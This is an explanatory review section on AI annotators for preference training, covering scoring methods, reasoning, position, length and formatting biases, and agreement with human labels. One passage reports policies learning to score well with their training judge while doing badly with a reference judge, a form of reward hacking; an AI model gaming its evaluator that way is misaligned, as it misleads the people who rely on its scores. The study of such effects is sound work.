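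### Four scoring set-ups on 60,829 pairs

Melikidze and colleagues tested their choice on pairs from UltraFeedback. Qwen3-235B scored both completions in each pair, either through the digit probabilities or by printing a score, with and without reasoning first. A pair counted as a match if the model gave a strictly higher score to the completion already labelled as better.

| Set-up | Match | Ties | Unreadable outputs |
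|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, no reasoning | 76.7% | 0.0% | 0 |
| Printed score, no reasoning | 75.4% | 14.7% | 275 |
| Probabilities after reasoning | 73.5% | 11.3% | 120 |
| Printed score after reasoning | 73.4% | 12.1% | 20,181 |

The 76.7% measures how often one language model agrees with another, not with people, whichever source the existing labels came from. They appear to be UltraFeedback's own, which Stanford AIMS Lab's *UltraFeedback* page describes as GPT-4 ratings from 1 to 5. This is uncertain because Melikidze and colleagues also write that the completions came from their own pool of models, which UltraFeedback's labels would not cover.

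The match rates also exaggerate the advantage of probabilities, because ties count as failures. A tie is less harmful than a wrong label, since a DPO pipeline can discard the tied pair. Without reasoning, printed scores matched the label on 75.4% of pairs and tied on 14.7%, so they contradicted it on only about 10%, compared with 23.3% for probability scoring. Breaking ties at random would have raised the printed scores' match rate to about 82.7%, so either the probabilities broke ties worse than chance or the researchers counted ties differently from their description.

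Other tests give better support for the expected score. On RewardBench 2, using it gave 0.744, compared with 0.698 for taking the most probable digit. On AlpacaEval, where the labels did come from people, agreement was 62.7% with the expected score and 60.4% with the most probable digit. These results and those of Wang and colleagues make the expected score a sensible default, especially as it needs no extra calls.

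The practical differences were larger. Each pair needed eight calls, one for each aspect of each completion, or about 486,000 in total. With reasoning and printed scores, about 4% of the outputs were in a format the script could not read. Reasoning also slowed the annotator from about 12,000 samples an hour to about 800, so every training round has to wait about fifteen times as long for its labels.

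### Whether the annotator should reason first

Melikidze and colleagues found that reasoning before scoring removed the information that probability scoring relies on. In 88.4% of cases, the model put all of its measurable probability on a single digit for every aspect of both completions. Once a model has written an argument for giving a 4, it will almost certainly print "4" next, even if the decision was evenly balanced before it began reasoning.

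Lee and colleagues had found the opposite in 2024. They asked PaLM 2 Large to explain which of two completions was better, added the explanation to the prompt, and then read the probabilities of "1" and "2". They compared the labels with human choices on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task:

| Task | Short prompt | Short prompt with reasoning | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
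| Summaries | 76.1% | 77.5% | 77.4% | 78.0% |
| Helpfulness | 67.8% | 69.1% | 67.6% | 67.8% |
| Harmlessness | 69.4% | 70.6% | 70.1% | 70.1% |

With these prompts, reasoning never reduced agreement, but it raised it by at most 1.4 points, and most of the benefit disappeared when the prompt already had detailed instructions. When the detailed prompt also included two worked examples, reasoning lowered agreement on harmlessness from 71.6% to 69.2%. Worked examples without reasoning had mixed effects. Two examples raised agreement on harmlessness from 69.4% to 72.1% with the short prompt, while eight lowered agreement on summaries from 77.4% to 69.8% with the detailed prompt. Sampling several explanations and averaging the resulting probabilities also reduced agreement.

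The format explains some of the disagreement. Lee and colleagues' annotator compared completions, while Melikidze and colleagues' scored them one at a time. Wang and colleagues tried both. When they used average scores, leaving out the explanation gave better results in 30 of 40 cases. For comparisons, the smaller models usually needed the explanation. Without it, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 74.2% to 68.6% on RewardBench, although GPT-4o did slightly better.

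These experiments mostly used models that wrote a short explanation because the prompt asked for one. Newer models learn to reason at length through reinforcement learning, and this has changed the results for some tasks. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared Qwen3 models of up to 4 billion parameters with their reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning made them about 10 points more accurate on RewardBench and less sensitive to several biases.

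*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar comparisons for models of up to 8 billion parameters, with results separated by subject. Reasoning helped mainly in maths and coding, where the annotator has to check steps. On safety and knowledge questions, it helped little and sometimes made the judgement worse, because the model brought in irrelevant considerations. The potential gain also shrank as the models grew, so a large annotator may benefit less than these small ones did.

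The two papers also differ on how much computation reasoning adds. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* reports less than twice the computation, while Zhang and colleagues report 3.4 to 11.2 times as many tokens, depending on the dataset. To save tokens, Zhang and colleagues trained a small router to predict which pairs need reasoning. On data like its training set, the router did at least as well as using reasoning for every pair, with roughly half the computation. A simpler option would be to use reasoning for maths and code prompts but not for ordinary conversation.

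Accuracy on a fixed benchmark may understate the value of reasoning in a training loop, where the policy adapts to the annotator. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained policies against small Qwen3 judges and used gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge. With non-reasoning judges, the policies learned to score well with the training judge but did badly with the reference judge. With reasoning judges, both scores kept rising, and most of the improvement came suddenly, after 700 to 1,000 training steps. The reference judge is also a language model, so the policies may have improved or may have found a style that both judges overrate.

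### When the order changes the verdict

Many annotators favour a completion because of where it appears in the prompt. The usual test shows the annotator each pair in both orders and counts how often the verdict changes. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that gpt-oss-120b picked the same position in both orders for 24% of summary pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 for 53%.

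Some papers instead report a judge's average lean towards one position, which is a much smaller number. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured this lean for 21 judges as the distance between the first answer's win rate and 50%. It ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen3 8B, and reasoning and frontier models generally did best. But a judge that favours the first position on some pairs and the second on just as many has no average lean, even though all of those labels are unreliable. A developer choosing an annotator therefore needs the flip rate as well.

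The direction of the bias also varies. Older papers usually describe a preference for the first answer. In *BayesJudge* (2026), order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's judgements on 908 summary pairs, and it favoured the second summary in 794 of them and the first in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 affected pairs and almost no overall preference for either position, so a correction that works for one annotator could make another worse.

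Bradley and Terry's model gives a simple picture of what happens. Suppose that appearing first adds a fixed bonus γ to a completion's reward:

$$p(\text{first wins}) = \sigma\big(r_{\text{first}} - r_{\text{second}} + \gamma\big)$$

With γ = 1, the first of two equally good completions wins 73% of the time. A completion whose reward is three points higher still wins 88% of the time from the second position, down from 95% without the bias. Swapping the order changes which completion is more likely to win only when their rewards differ by less than γ. This fits *Pair Difficulty Matters*, which found most of the bias on close pairs in a task where teachers had judged which texts were easier for students. In iterative training, both completions in a pair come from the same policy and may become more alike as training proceeds, so order could matter more in later rounds.

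The standard remedy is to ask the annotator twice, with the order of the completions swapped, which doubles the number of calls. Developers combine the two answers in different ways. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) uses a strict rule, recording a win only if the annotator prefers the same completion in both orders. For DPO, this rule means discarding the other pairs, which could be a quarter or more of the data with the annotators above.

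Lee and colleagues average the probabilities from the two orders instead. Suppose completion A has a 90% chance of winning when it comes first and a 40% chance when it comes second. The two printed verdicts contradict each other, but the average is 65%, a mild preference for A. Wang and colleagues compared the two methods using Llama 3.1 8B with the option of a tie. Accuracy on RewardBench was 56.7% when they combined the verdicts from the two orders, and 73.1% when they combined the probabilities before reading a verdict. The 65% should be kept as a soft label or the pair should be dropped, because recording a firm win would hide the uncertainty.

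A developer who can't afford twice the calls can at least randomise the order. This doesn't correct any individual label, but it turns a consistent preference for one position into random noise, which does less harm in training. The developer can also estimate the order effect statistically. *DIAL* (2026) does this for panels of several judges, separating the order effect from the underlying preference before it uses a limited number of human comparisons. If γ were known in the simple model above, the developer could also identify which pairs need a second call. With γ = 1, a first answer above 88% or below 50% for the first completion could not reverse after a swap. Real annotators are less regular than this, so the developer would need to test the rule on a sample of swapped pairs.

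Scoring completions separately avoids the problem of which one comes first, but the scores can still depend on the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores and the criteria. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studies this effect and addresses it by rotating the list so that each score appears equally often in each position, which takes ten calls per completion on a five-point scale. That is probably excessive for making preference pairs, because a fixed prompt shifts all the scores in roughly the same direction and only their relative order matters.

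Swapping the order of the completions has no effect on a preference for longer answers or for the annotator's own writing, because neither bias depends on position.

### Splitting a hard judgement into easier ones

Swapping the order of the completions and asking for reasoning may not be enough for questions with a right answer. *HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) used both with GPT-3.5 Turbo and averaged the scores from the two orders. When people checked 500 pairs in each main category, the labels were 78.1% accurate on open questions but only 55.6% on maths and 48.1% on multiple-choice questions. The annotator could not solve all the problems, and it tended to give higher scores to detailed, well-presented answers even when they were wrong.

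Li and colleagues replaced the single comparison with three stages:

1. The annotator extracts the final answer from each completion and checks it against a standard answer.
2. A script sorts the completions into correct and wrong, and every correct one beats every wrong one. Two wrong completions count as a tie, which produces no training signal.
3. The annotator compares the correct completions with each other, looking at the steps of the reasoning.

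Suppose the answer to a maths problem is 62 and four completions end with 62, 62, 58 and 26. The first two stages settle four of the six pairs without judging quality. The pair of wrong answers is discarded, and the annotator only has to compare the two correct ones.

With an answer key, GPT-3.5's accuracy as an annotator rose to 80.0% on maths and 82.2% on multiple-choice questions. Part of the gain comes from excluding ties, which leaves out pairs where both answers are wrong, but a DPO pipeline can do without labels for those pairs. GPT-3.5 is old, and a current annotator would solve many more of the problems unaided. However, checking an answer against a key is still easier than solving the problem, and the key also protects against confident mistakes that the annotator and the policy share.

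Li and colleagues then trained a policy on each set of labels with reinforcement learning. In human evaluation, both policies won more comparisons than they lost against the starting model. The share of answers that evaluators found satisfactory fell by 4.6 percentage points with the basic labels, mainly because some answers became less correct. It rose by 2.1 points with the staged labels. The evaluation had only 240 prompts, so these changes are about eleven answers and five answers respectively. The policy trained on the staged labels also had 1,000 extra safety prompts in its training data, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

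## How often AI labels agree with human judgement

Most preference pairs have no known correct label, so developers usually check an AI annotator by comparing its labels with people's. In published tests on general chat, strong models have chosen the same completion as a person on 63% to 85% of pairs. People agree with each other about as often, so many developers accept a model's labels as a substitute for human ones. Much of the variation in these rates comes from how researchers choose the pairs, count ties and combine human votes. A difference of a few percentage points in agreement also does not reliably predict how good the trained policy will be.

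### Raw agreement, chance and the human ceiling

Raw agreement is the share of items that two annotators label the same way. Some of it is luck, since two annotators tossing coins would agree on half of all pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the observed agreement, and *p_e* is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For pairs in random order with no ties, *p_e* is about 0.5, so raw agreement of 78% gives a kappa of 0.56.

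Kappa corrects more for chance agreement when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two annotators each call 90% of completions harmless. By chance, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) describes the same effect in comparisons where one model wins most of the time. Some studies instead use Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance but allows any number of raters. Its ordinal form treats a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

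The human ceiling is how often people agree with each other on the same items. Researchers use it as a target for models, but a model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose one completion in every pair is better, a person picks it 80% of the time, the AI annotator picks it 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The person and the AI agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of pairs. Two such people agree on only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%.

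Many studies compare the model with the majority vote of several people rather than with one person, which raises its score. If three people are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time, because the other two usually outvote one person's mistake.

| Annotator | Agreement with one person | Agreement with a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
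| Right 80% of the time, like the people | 68% | 74% |
| Right 90% of the time | 74% | 82% |
| Always right | 80% | 90% |

An annotator no better than the human annotators would therefore agree with the majority on 74% of pairs and seem to beat the human rate of 68%. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports that a model agreed with the human majority more than individual annotators agreed with each other, but warns that the comparison is not symmetric.

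He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, used an existing dataset in which nine students had rated the readability of 124 pieces of code. Mistral Large's ratings had an alpha of 0.28 with the students' median, while the students' alpha with each other was only 0.23, so the model looked like the better rater. But when the researchers compared each student with the median of the other eight, the students' alpha rose to 0.40, higher than the model's.

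The calculation also fails when the annotator and the person make the same mistakes. Suppose both are right on 80% of pairs and half of each one's mistakes fall on the same pairs, perhaps because both favour longer answers. They are both right on 70% of pairs and both wrong on 10%, so they agree on 80%. The more accurate annotator in the earlier example, whose mistakes were independent of the person's, agreed with the person on only 74%, so a developer who chose by agreement would pick the less accurate annotator.

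### Results on chat and summaries

In MT-Bench, a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 matched human votes 85% of the time and people matched each other 81% of the time when ties were left out. With ties as a third possible answer, these figures fell to 66% and 63%. The study is the source of the common claim, cited in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), that strong judges agree with people on more than 80% of general chat comparisons.

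AlpacaFarm, another 2023 project, used language models to simulate crowd workers. Its simulated annotator agreed with the majority of crowd workers on about 65% of pairs, and a single worker agreed with the majority of the others on about 66%. The crowd workers' labels later became part of AlpacaEval. In the test by Melikidze and colleagues, Qwen3-235B agreed with them on 62.7% of pairs, only about three points below a typical crowd worker.

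The 78.0% agreement that Lee and colleagues report for PaLM 2 on Reddit summaries looks much better, partly because they kept only pairs on which the human annotator was highly confident. They compare it with an earlier estimate of 73–77% agreement between humans on the dataset. If both figures covered the same pairs and the errors were independent, people would be right about 85% of the time and PaLM 2 about 90%. But leaving out the close calls made PaLM 2's task easier, so its real advantage over people was probably smaller and may not have existed.

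With the best prompts, PaLM 2 agreed with people on 69.1% of pairs for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness. People find these conversations hard to judge too. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had two graduate students each label the same 720 pairs from this public collection, with "no preference" allowed as an answer. The students gave the same answer on 59% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.40. If "no preference" from either student counts as agreement, the figure rises to 81%.

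Even one person's judgements were not very stable. In a separate session, the same students rated each answer on its own from 1 to 5. The preferences implied by those ratings matched the students' own direct choices on only 60% of pairs, or 88% when "no preference" counted as agreement. A model that matches one human label 70% of the time on this kind of data may have little room for improvement.

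### Current models, task by task

In recent results on open conversation, agreement depends heavily on what users are judging. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's preferences between answers that contained advertising. With ties allowed, a majority vote of eight models matched the human label only about half the time, compared with about a third for random guessing. A small Qwen3 model trained on human preferences did better than the vote. The eight models apparently made similar mistakes, so adding more of them could not replace the human data.

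Factual work has a firmer standard, but models still differ widely in how often they agree with people. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026), two researchers scored 73 claims from AI research reports on a five-point scale and gave identical scores to 58% of them. GPT-5 matched the first researcher on 56% of the claims, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 27% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 19%. Gemini and Claude mostly scored higher than the researchers but ranked the claims in a broadly similar order (rank correlations of 0.63 and 0.51, against 0.72 for the second researcher). A judge that scores everything one point too high can still rank the two completions in a preference pair correctly, so exact matches understate how useful these models would be for DPO.

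*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) let people submit their own datasets and choose between two anonymous AI-written analyses, which could differ in both facts and presentation. On 500 of these comparisons, GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with the user 66.2% of the time, MiMo V2.6 Pro 66.6% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 67.2%. Only one user judged each pair, so we don't know how often two people would agree. If users picked the better report 80% of the time, and their errors were independent of the model's, 67% agreement would mean that the model was right about 78% of the time. If users were right only 67% of the time, a model that was always right would also agree with them 67% of the time.

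For mathematics, agreement with people is less informative, because a person who has not solved the problem may also prefer a well-presented wrong answer. Accuracy against a known solution is a better measure. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 misjudged 14 of 20 maths cases with an ordinary prompt, 6 when it first worked through the problem, and 3 when it had a reference answer. Li and colleagues later saw a similar improvement when they gave GPT-3.5 an answer key. The GPT-4 error rates are out of date, but a developer can still measure accuracy whenever the answers are known.

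Agreement on safety can be high when the annotator has a specific rule to apply. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people checked whether 90 responses violated a particular rubric item, with two people per response. The model agreed with individual annotators 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), almost as often as the annotators agreed with each other (88.9%, kappa 0.76), though 90 responses are too few to detect a small difference.

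Agreement with human judgement can vary widely between criteria within one safety evaluation. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three models as judges of replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Their agreement with the human consensus, measured by kappa, was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. A majority vote of the three reached 0.74, no better than Gemini alone. For individual criteria, the vote's kappa ranged from 0.97 for whether the reply failed to refer the user to help to 0.34 for whether it embellished the user's beliefs. A developer could reasonably use AI labels for the first criterion and have people label the second.

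Results in expert fields are mixed. *DeepSurvey* (2026), which covers AI-written literature surveys, reports an average kappa of 0.65 between the model and human experts, and 0.70 between experts. Agreement was much weaker in medicine. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had three models and clinical specialists judge the same pairs of answers to the same questions, then compared the resulting rankings of AI systems. On a scale where 1 is an identical ranking and −1 a reversed one, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.467, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.267 and GPT-5.5 scored −0.200. The models generally agreed with the specialists on the best system but not on the order of the rest. Small differences between similar systems can change a ranking, so these scores do not show what share of individual labels was wrong.

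He, Shan and colleagues also tested current models on software texts, including commit messages, in which programmers explain changes to code. The table gives each judge's agreement (alpha) with the median human rating. The human column compares each person's ratings with the median of the others' ratings. The earlier judge was GPT-4 for commit messages and Mistral Large for readability.

| What people rated | Human | Earlier judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
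|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well a message describes the change | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| How well it explains the reason | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| How readable the code is | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The newer models agreed with people more than GPT-4 did on one task and less on two, even though they are much better at programming, so greater ability does not guarantee closer agreement on matters of taste. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the newer models, because the researchers reused prompts from the original studies. Alpha is also lower when a judge is consistently stricter or more generous than people, and that difference would matter less for preference pairs.

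### Why the figures differ

The choice of items can change a result even when the judge and the raters stay the same. He, Shan and colleagues looked at code summaries that three people had each scored differently. GPT-4 Turbo's alpha with the median rating was above 0.4, while the people's alpha with each other was close to zero. Selecting items because the raters disagree automatically lowers the raters' agreement but has no such effect on a judge who played no part in the selection, so this gap is not good evidence that the model was much better than people on hard cases. When the researchers put a person in the judge's place and used the other two raters to select the contested summaries, that person's lead was about as large as GPT-4 Turbo's had been on the first set. GPT-4 Turbo's lead on the new set was smaller than the person's.

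The instructions given to annotators also affect how often they agree. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, asked people to label hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. In a first pilot with one broad question, chance-corrected agreement was 0.175. In the next pilot, they asked separately whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrayed them negatively, and agreement was 0.49. The ceiling on a model's agreement with human labels therefore depends partly on how well the researchers define the task, and a model can look poor because the question is vague.

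The model and human annotators may also interpret the same instructions differently. In the drug discovery study, the model kept to the exact wording of the criteria, while the human annotators considered how useful the answer would be in practice. A model can therefore label consistently and still disagree with people. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which two small judge models gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with a human panel's.

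A published agreement rate may not hold for a developer's own pairs. Many benchmarks compare answers from different models, which can vary widely in quality. Answers from a single policy may be closer in quality, so agreement could be lower for both models and people. The developer needs a sample from the current policy, with two or more people labelling each pair to measure how often people agree with each other, which is the ceiling for the AI labeller. With 500 pairs and agreement near 70%, the margin of error is about four percentage points. With 73 items, as in the research claims above, it is more than ten.

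### Agreement and the quality of the trained policy

Lee and colleagues compared human and AI labels by training one reward model on preferences from humans and another on preferences from PaLM 2 Large, then using each to train a policy with reinforcement learning. Human evaluators ranked the answers without knowing which policy had written them. The policies wrote longer answers than the SFT model, so the researchers also estimated win rates at equal length, which are shown in brackets.

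| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI-labelled policy over SFT model | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| Human-labelled policy over SFT model | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| AI-labelled policy over human-labelled policy | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |

Before the length adjustment, none of the differences in the table between the AI-labelled and human-labelled policies was statistically significant. Length explained more than half of the apparent gain on summaries, and the share was about the same for both types of policy. Training on both sets of labels together did no better than training on human labels alone.

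On harmless dialogue, evaluators judged 88% of the AI-labelled policy's responses harmless, compared with 76% for the human-labelled policy and 64% for the SFT model. The AI-labelled policy's lead is surprising because PaLM 2 agreed with people on only about 72% of the harmlessness pairs. One possible explanation is that the human labels were noisy, as Dsouza and Kovatchev's results suggest, and PaLM 2 applied the instructions more consistently. The evaluators also had a simpler task than the annotators, since they judged each response on its own rather than choosing the safer of two. The harmless rate also doesn't measure usefulness, so a policy that refused every request would score very well.

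The reward models would not have predicted these results. On human preferences held out from training, the model trained on human labels was more accurate on every task:

| Task | Reward model from AI labels | Reward model from human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 74.2% | 79.3% |
| Helpful dialogue | 67.8% | 76.0% |
| Harmless dialogue | 69.7% | 72.1% |

The reward models differed most in accuracy on helpful dialogue, where the policies were equally good. On harmless dialogue, the less accurate reward model produced the better policy. The test favoured human labels because the held-out preferences came from the same source. A reward model could become more accurate by learning the annotators' habits without becoming better at improving the policy.

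An improvement of about two points in label agreement seemed to help in Lee and colleagues' experiment with two summarising policies, whose labels agreed with people's on 76.1% and 78.0% of pairs. Evaluators preferred the second policy 59% of the time, or an estimated 55% at equal length. However, the reward model trained on the first set of labels was more accurate, at 77.9% compared with 74.2% for the second. The two sets of labels came from different prompts, so something about the prompts other than the agreement rate could explain these results.

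These experiments used reinforcement learning with small models from 2023. The same labels could have different effects in DPO, which trains the policy directly on the labels without a separate reward model.

A study of simulated movement also found that labels can differ without much effect on the policy, at least for a while. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained a two-legged figure to stand, walk and run. In each of ten rounds, 50 people compared each pair of movements, and the majority choice became the label. The researchers trained other policies on synthetic labels, which came from a hand-written formula for good movement rather than a language model. The table gives average performance on a scale where a policy trained directly on the formula would score 1.

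| Task | Before the last round: human labels | Before the last round: synthetic labels | After it: human labels | After it: synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Human and synthetic labels agreed least often on the standing task, yet the policies trained on each performed it almost equally well until the last round. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that policies can perform similarly without close label agreement. They think the gap appeared in the last round because people struggled to choose between two movements that were both nearly right. But the formula that produced the synthetic labels also scored the final policies, which gave those labels an advantage. Metcalf and colleagues also found that using only pairs with strong human agreement did not meaningfully improve the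 policies.

If a similar pattern holds for language models, human labels may be most useful in early rounds, when the differences are obvious, and the choice of annotator may matter more in later rounds. The movement study can't establish this, because no formula can determine which of two good answers to a user is better.

More data can also compensate for lower agreement. In the TikTok study, Hakimi and colleagues trained classifiers on either 3,800 human labels or 24,774 labels from GPT-5.2. The larger set produced better classifiers, even though the test labels came from people. This advantage appeared only when GPT-5.2 answered the same two questions as the human annotators. However, classifying comments is simpler than ranking completions, and more data would not correct a consistent bias.

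Agreement is therefore most useful for rejecting an annotator that is barely better than chance on the developer's task, or well below the human ceiling. It is much less useful for choosing between annotators whose agreement rates differ by a few points. Tao and Li's tiny annotator often disagreed with human labels, but this did little harm because most disagreements were over completions of similar quality. Another annotator with the same agreement rate could do far more damage if its mistakes were on dangerous answers or always favoured longer ones.

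### Whose judgement to use as the standard

A high agreement rate means less when the human labels are less accurate. Crowd workers are the easiest people to recruit, but they may lack the knowledge to spot an error and have no personal use for the answer. *INFOBENCH* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) compared how accurately experts, crowd workers and GPT-4 checked whether responses met detailed instructions. Experts were more accurate than either crowd workers or GPT-4, but GPT-4 was still highly accurate and was cheaper than the experts. Treating crowd labels as the truth on such a task would count some of a good annotator's correct labels as mistakes.

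Combining labels from several crowd workers can bring the standard much closer to expert judgement. Hakimi and colleagues had a specialist relabel 120 of their comments without seeing the crowd's answers. The specialist agreed with the crowd majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the workers were unanimous. The average kappa was 0.65 between the specialist and individual workers, compared with 0.47 between workers. This supports using a majority vote when ordinary readers can understand the question. A majority vote would not help with a medical answer if most of the crowd shared a misconception.

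Experts and users can also want different things. In 37 of the DSArena comparisons, all three judging models rated one report's charts as better and the other report as more correct. Users chose the more correct report 40.5% of the time, compared with 67.6% to 78.4% for the models. In one case, a user preferred a report with stronger charts, but all three models chose the other, two of them citing its more careful handling of incomplete survival data.

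Under the usual measure, the models' choices in those 37 pairs are labelling errors. But a developer training an AI data analyst might prefer them, since a user looking at an attractive chart may not notice that the conclusion is wrong. However, the models themselves decided which report was more correct, which weakens this argument. An independent statistician would have to check the pairs to establish whether the models were right.

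People and models sometimes give the same label for different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority on 88.3% to 88.9% of ethical judgements, while agreement among the human annotators was 88.1%. Agreement among frontier models was higher, at 91.2%. But the considerations the models selected as grounds for their answers diverged from those people selected. DPO uses only the label, so the reasons make no difference on pairs a person has checked. They could matter on new kinds of prompts, where different reasons may lead to different choices.

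The right human standard depends on what the policy is for. For tone and general helpfulness, the people who will use the model are the natural judges, and several votes per pair are better than one. For medical, legal or statistical content, experts need to judge correctness, while users can judge clarity. Keeping the two sets of labels separate lets the developer see whether an annotator is missing errors or has different taste.

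## Annotator biases and how human labels correct them

Random label errors mostly weaken training, while consistent ones teach the policy the annotator's bias, as the tablecloth example showed. Human labels on a random sample of pairs can show which kind of error an annotator makes and can partly correct the training loss.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose people prefer completion A to completion B 80% of the time, and the annotator matches their labels but flips one in five at random. A then wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of comparisons. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy's margin equals the log-odds of winning, so the flips lower the target margin from 1.39 to 0.75. If two completions are equally good, random flips leave the odds even and don't push training towards either one. The flips reduce each pair's signal to about 60% of what it was, so the developer needs roughly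 2.8 times as many pairs (1/0.6²) for an equally precise estimate.

Now suppose the annotator adds a fixed bonus *b* to the reward of the longer completion. If the longer of two equally good completions wins 57% of the time, *b* is log(0.57/0.43), or 0.28. The policy that minimises the DPO loss turns this bonus into a gap between log-ratios:

$$h(y_{\text{long}}) - h(y_{\text{short}}) = \frac{b}{\beta}$$

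With β = 0.1, the gap is 2.8. The odds of writing the longer completion rather than the shorter one would be about 17 times what they were under the reference model. Real training stops well short of this point. Adding a second annotator with the same bias doesn't reduce the bonus.

### Length

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, four annotators compared summaries of 200 Guardian science articles. The longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons, although winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers. The researchers then limited every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, using a program that counted the words and sent the summary back for revision if it missed the target. The average gap fell to about one word, and the longer summary won 57% of the time. Some of the original wins may have been deserved, because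 a longer summary can cover more of the article, and the researchers had no human labels to separate better coverage from a bias towards length.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gives a cleaner test of length bias, using 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased annotator should have called each pair a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. The table also shows the equivalent score for formatting.

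| Annotator | Longer over shorter | Markdown over plain prose |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With 50 pairs, the margin of error on the length scores could be as large as 0.28, so GPT-4o and Claude may have no length preference. Soumik also included 25 pairs in which the shorter answer had been cut off, and all five annotators chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. A developer needs both kinds of pair, because without the second kind, an annotator that always chose the shorter answer would look unbiased.

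*Reliability without Validity*, by contrast, found almost no length bias. All 21 judges had length-bias scores below 0.011 on MT-Bench, although the paper warns that it used one prompt and one way of measuring length differences. GPT-4o-mini, one of the four annotators that favoured longer summaries, had the highest score, at 0.010. The size of the bias evidently depends on the task and the measure, so testing a model on the developer's own prompts is more informative than relying on a published figure.

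If the developer already has labels, a regression can estimate the effect of length. Lee and colleagues produced the equal-length win rates given earlier by fitting a logistic regression that predicted the winner from the ratio of the two lengths, then taking its prediction for a ratio of 1. To test an annotator, a developer could fit the same regression to its labels and to human labels for the same pairs. People often favour longer answers too, so the bias that matters is the difference between the two estimates.

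### Style over correctness

The formatting scores in the table are mostly larger than the length scores. Soumik gave the annotators the same content as plain prose and in markdown, with headings, bold text and lists. Two people also judged 30 of the pairs, to check whether markdown simply made the answers easier to read. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average. Four of the five models chose it 73% to 97% of the time, and GPT-4o was close to the people at 53%. The human sample is small, but the largest gap, 40 percentage points, is too large to be due to chance.

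A preference for markdown does the most damage when it outweighs a factual error. The LLMBar benchmark tests for this with 419 pairs in which the worse answer has superficially attractive features. A developer can build a similar test from questions with known answers by formatting the wrong answer carefully and leaving the right one plain. If the annotator is less accurate on these pairs than on the same pairs in matching formats, presentation is affecting its judgement of correctness.

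*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) extends this approach to jargon, vagueness and flattery. A language model rewrites an answer to add one feature. It can then rewrite the result to remove the feature, so that both versions have been through the rewriting model. The researchers also create corrective training data for the policy by taking pairs in which neither completion has the feature and adding it to the rejected one.

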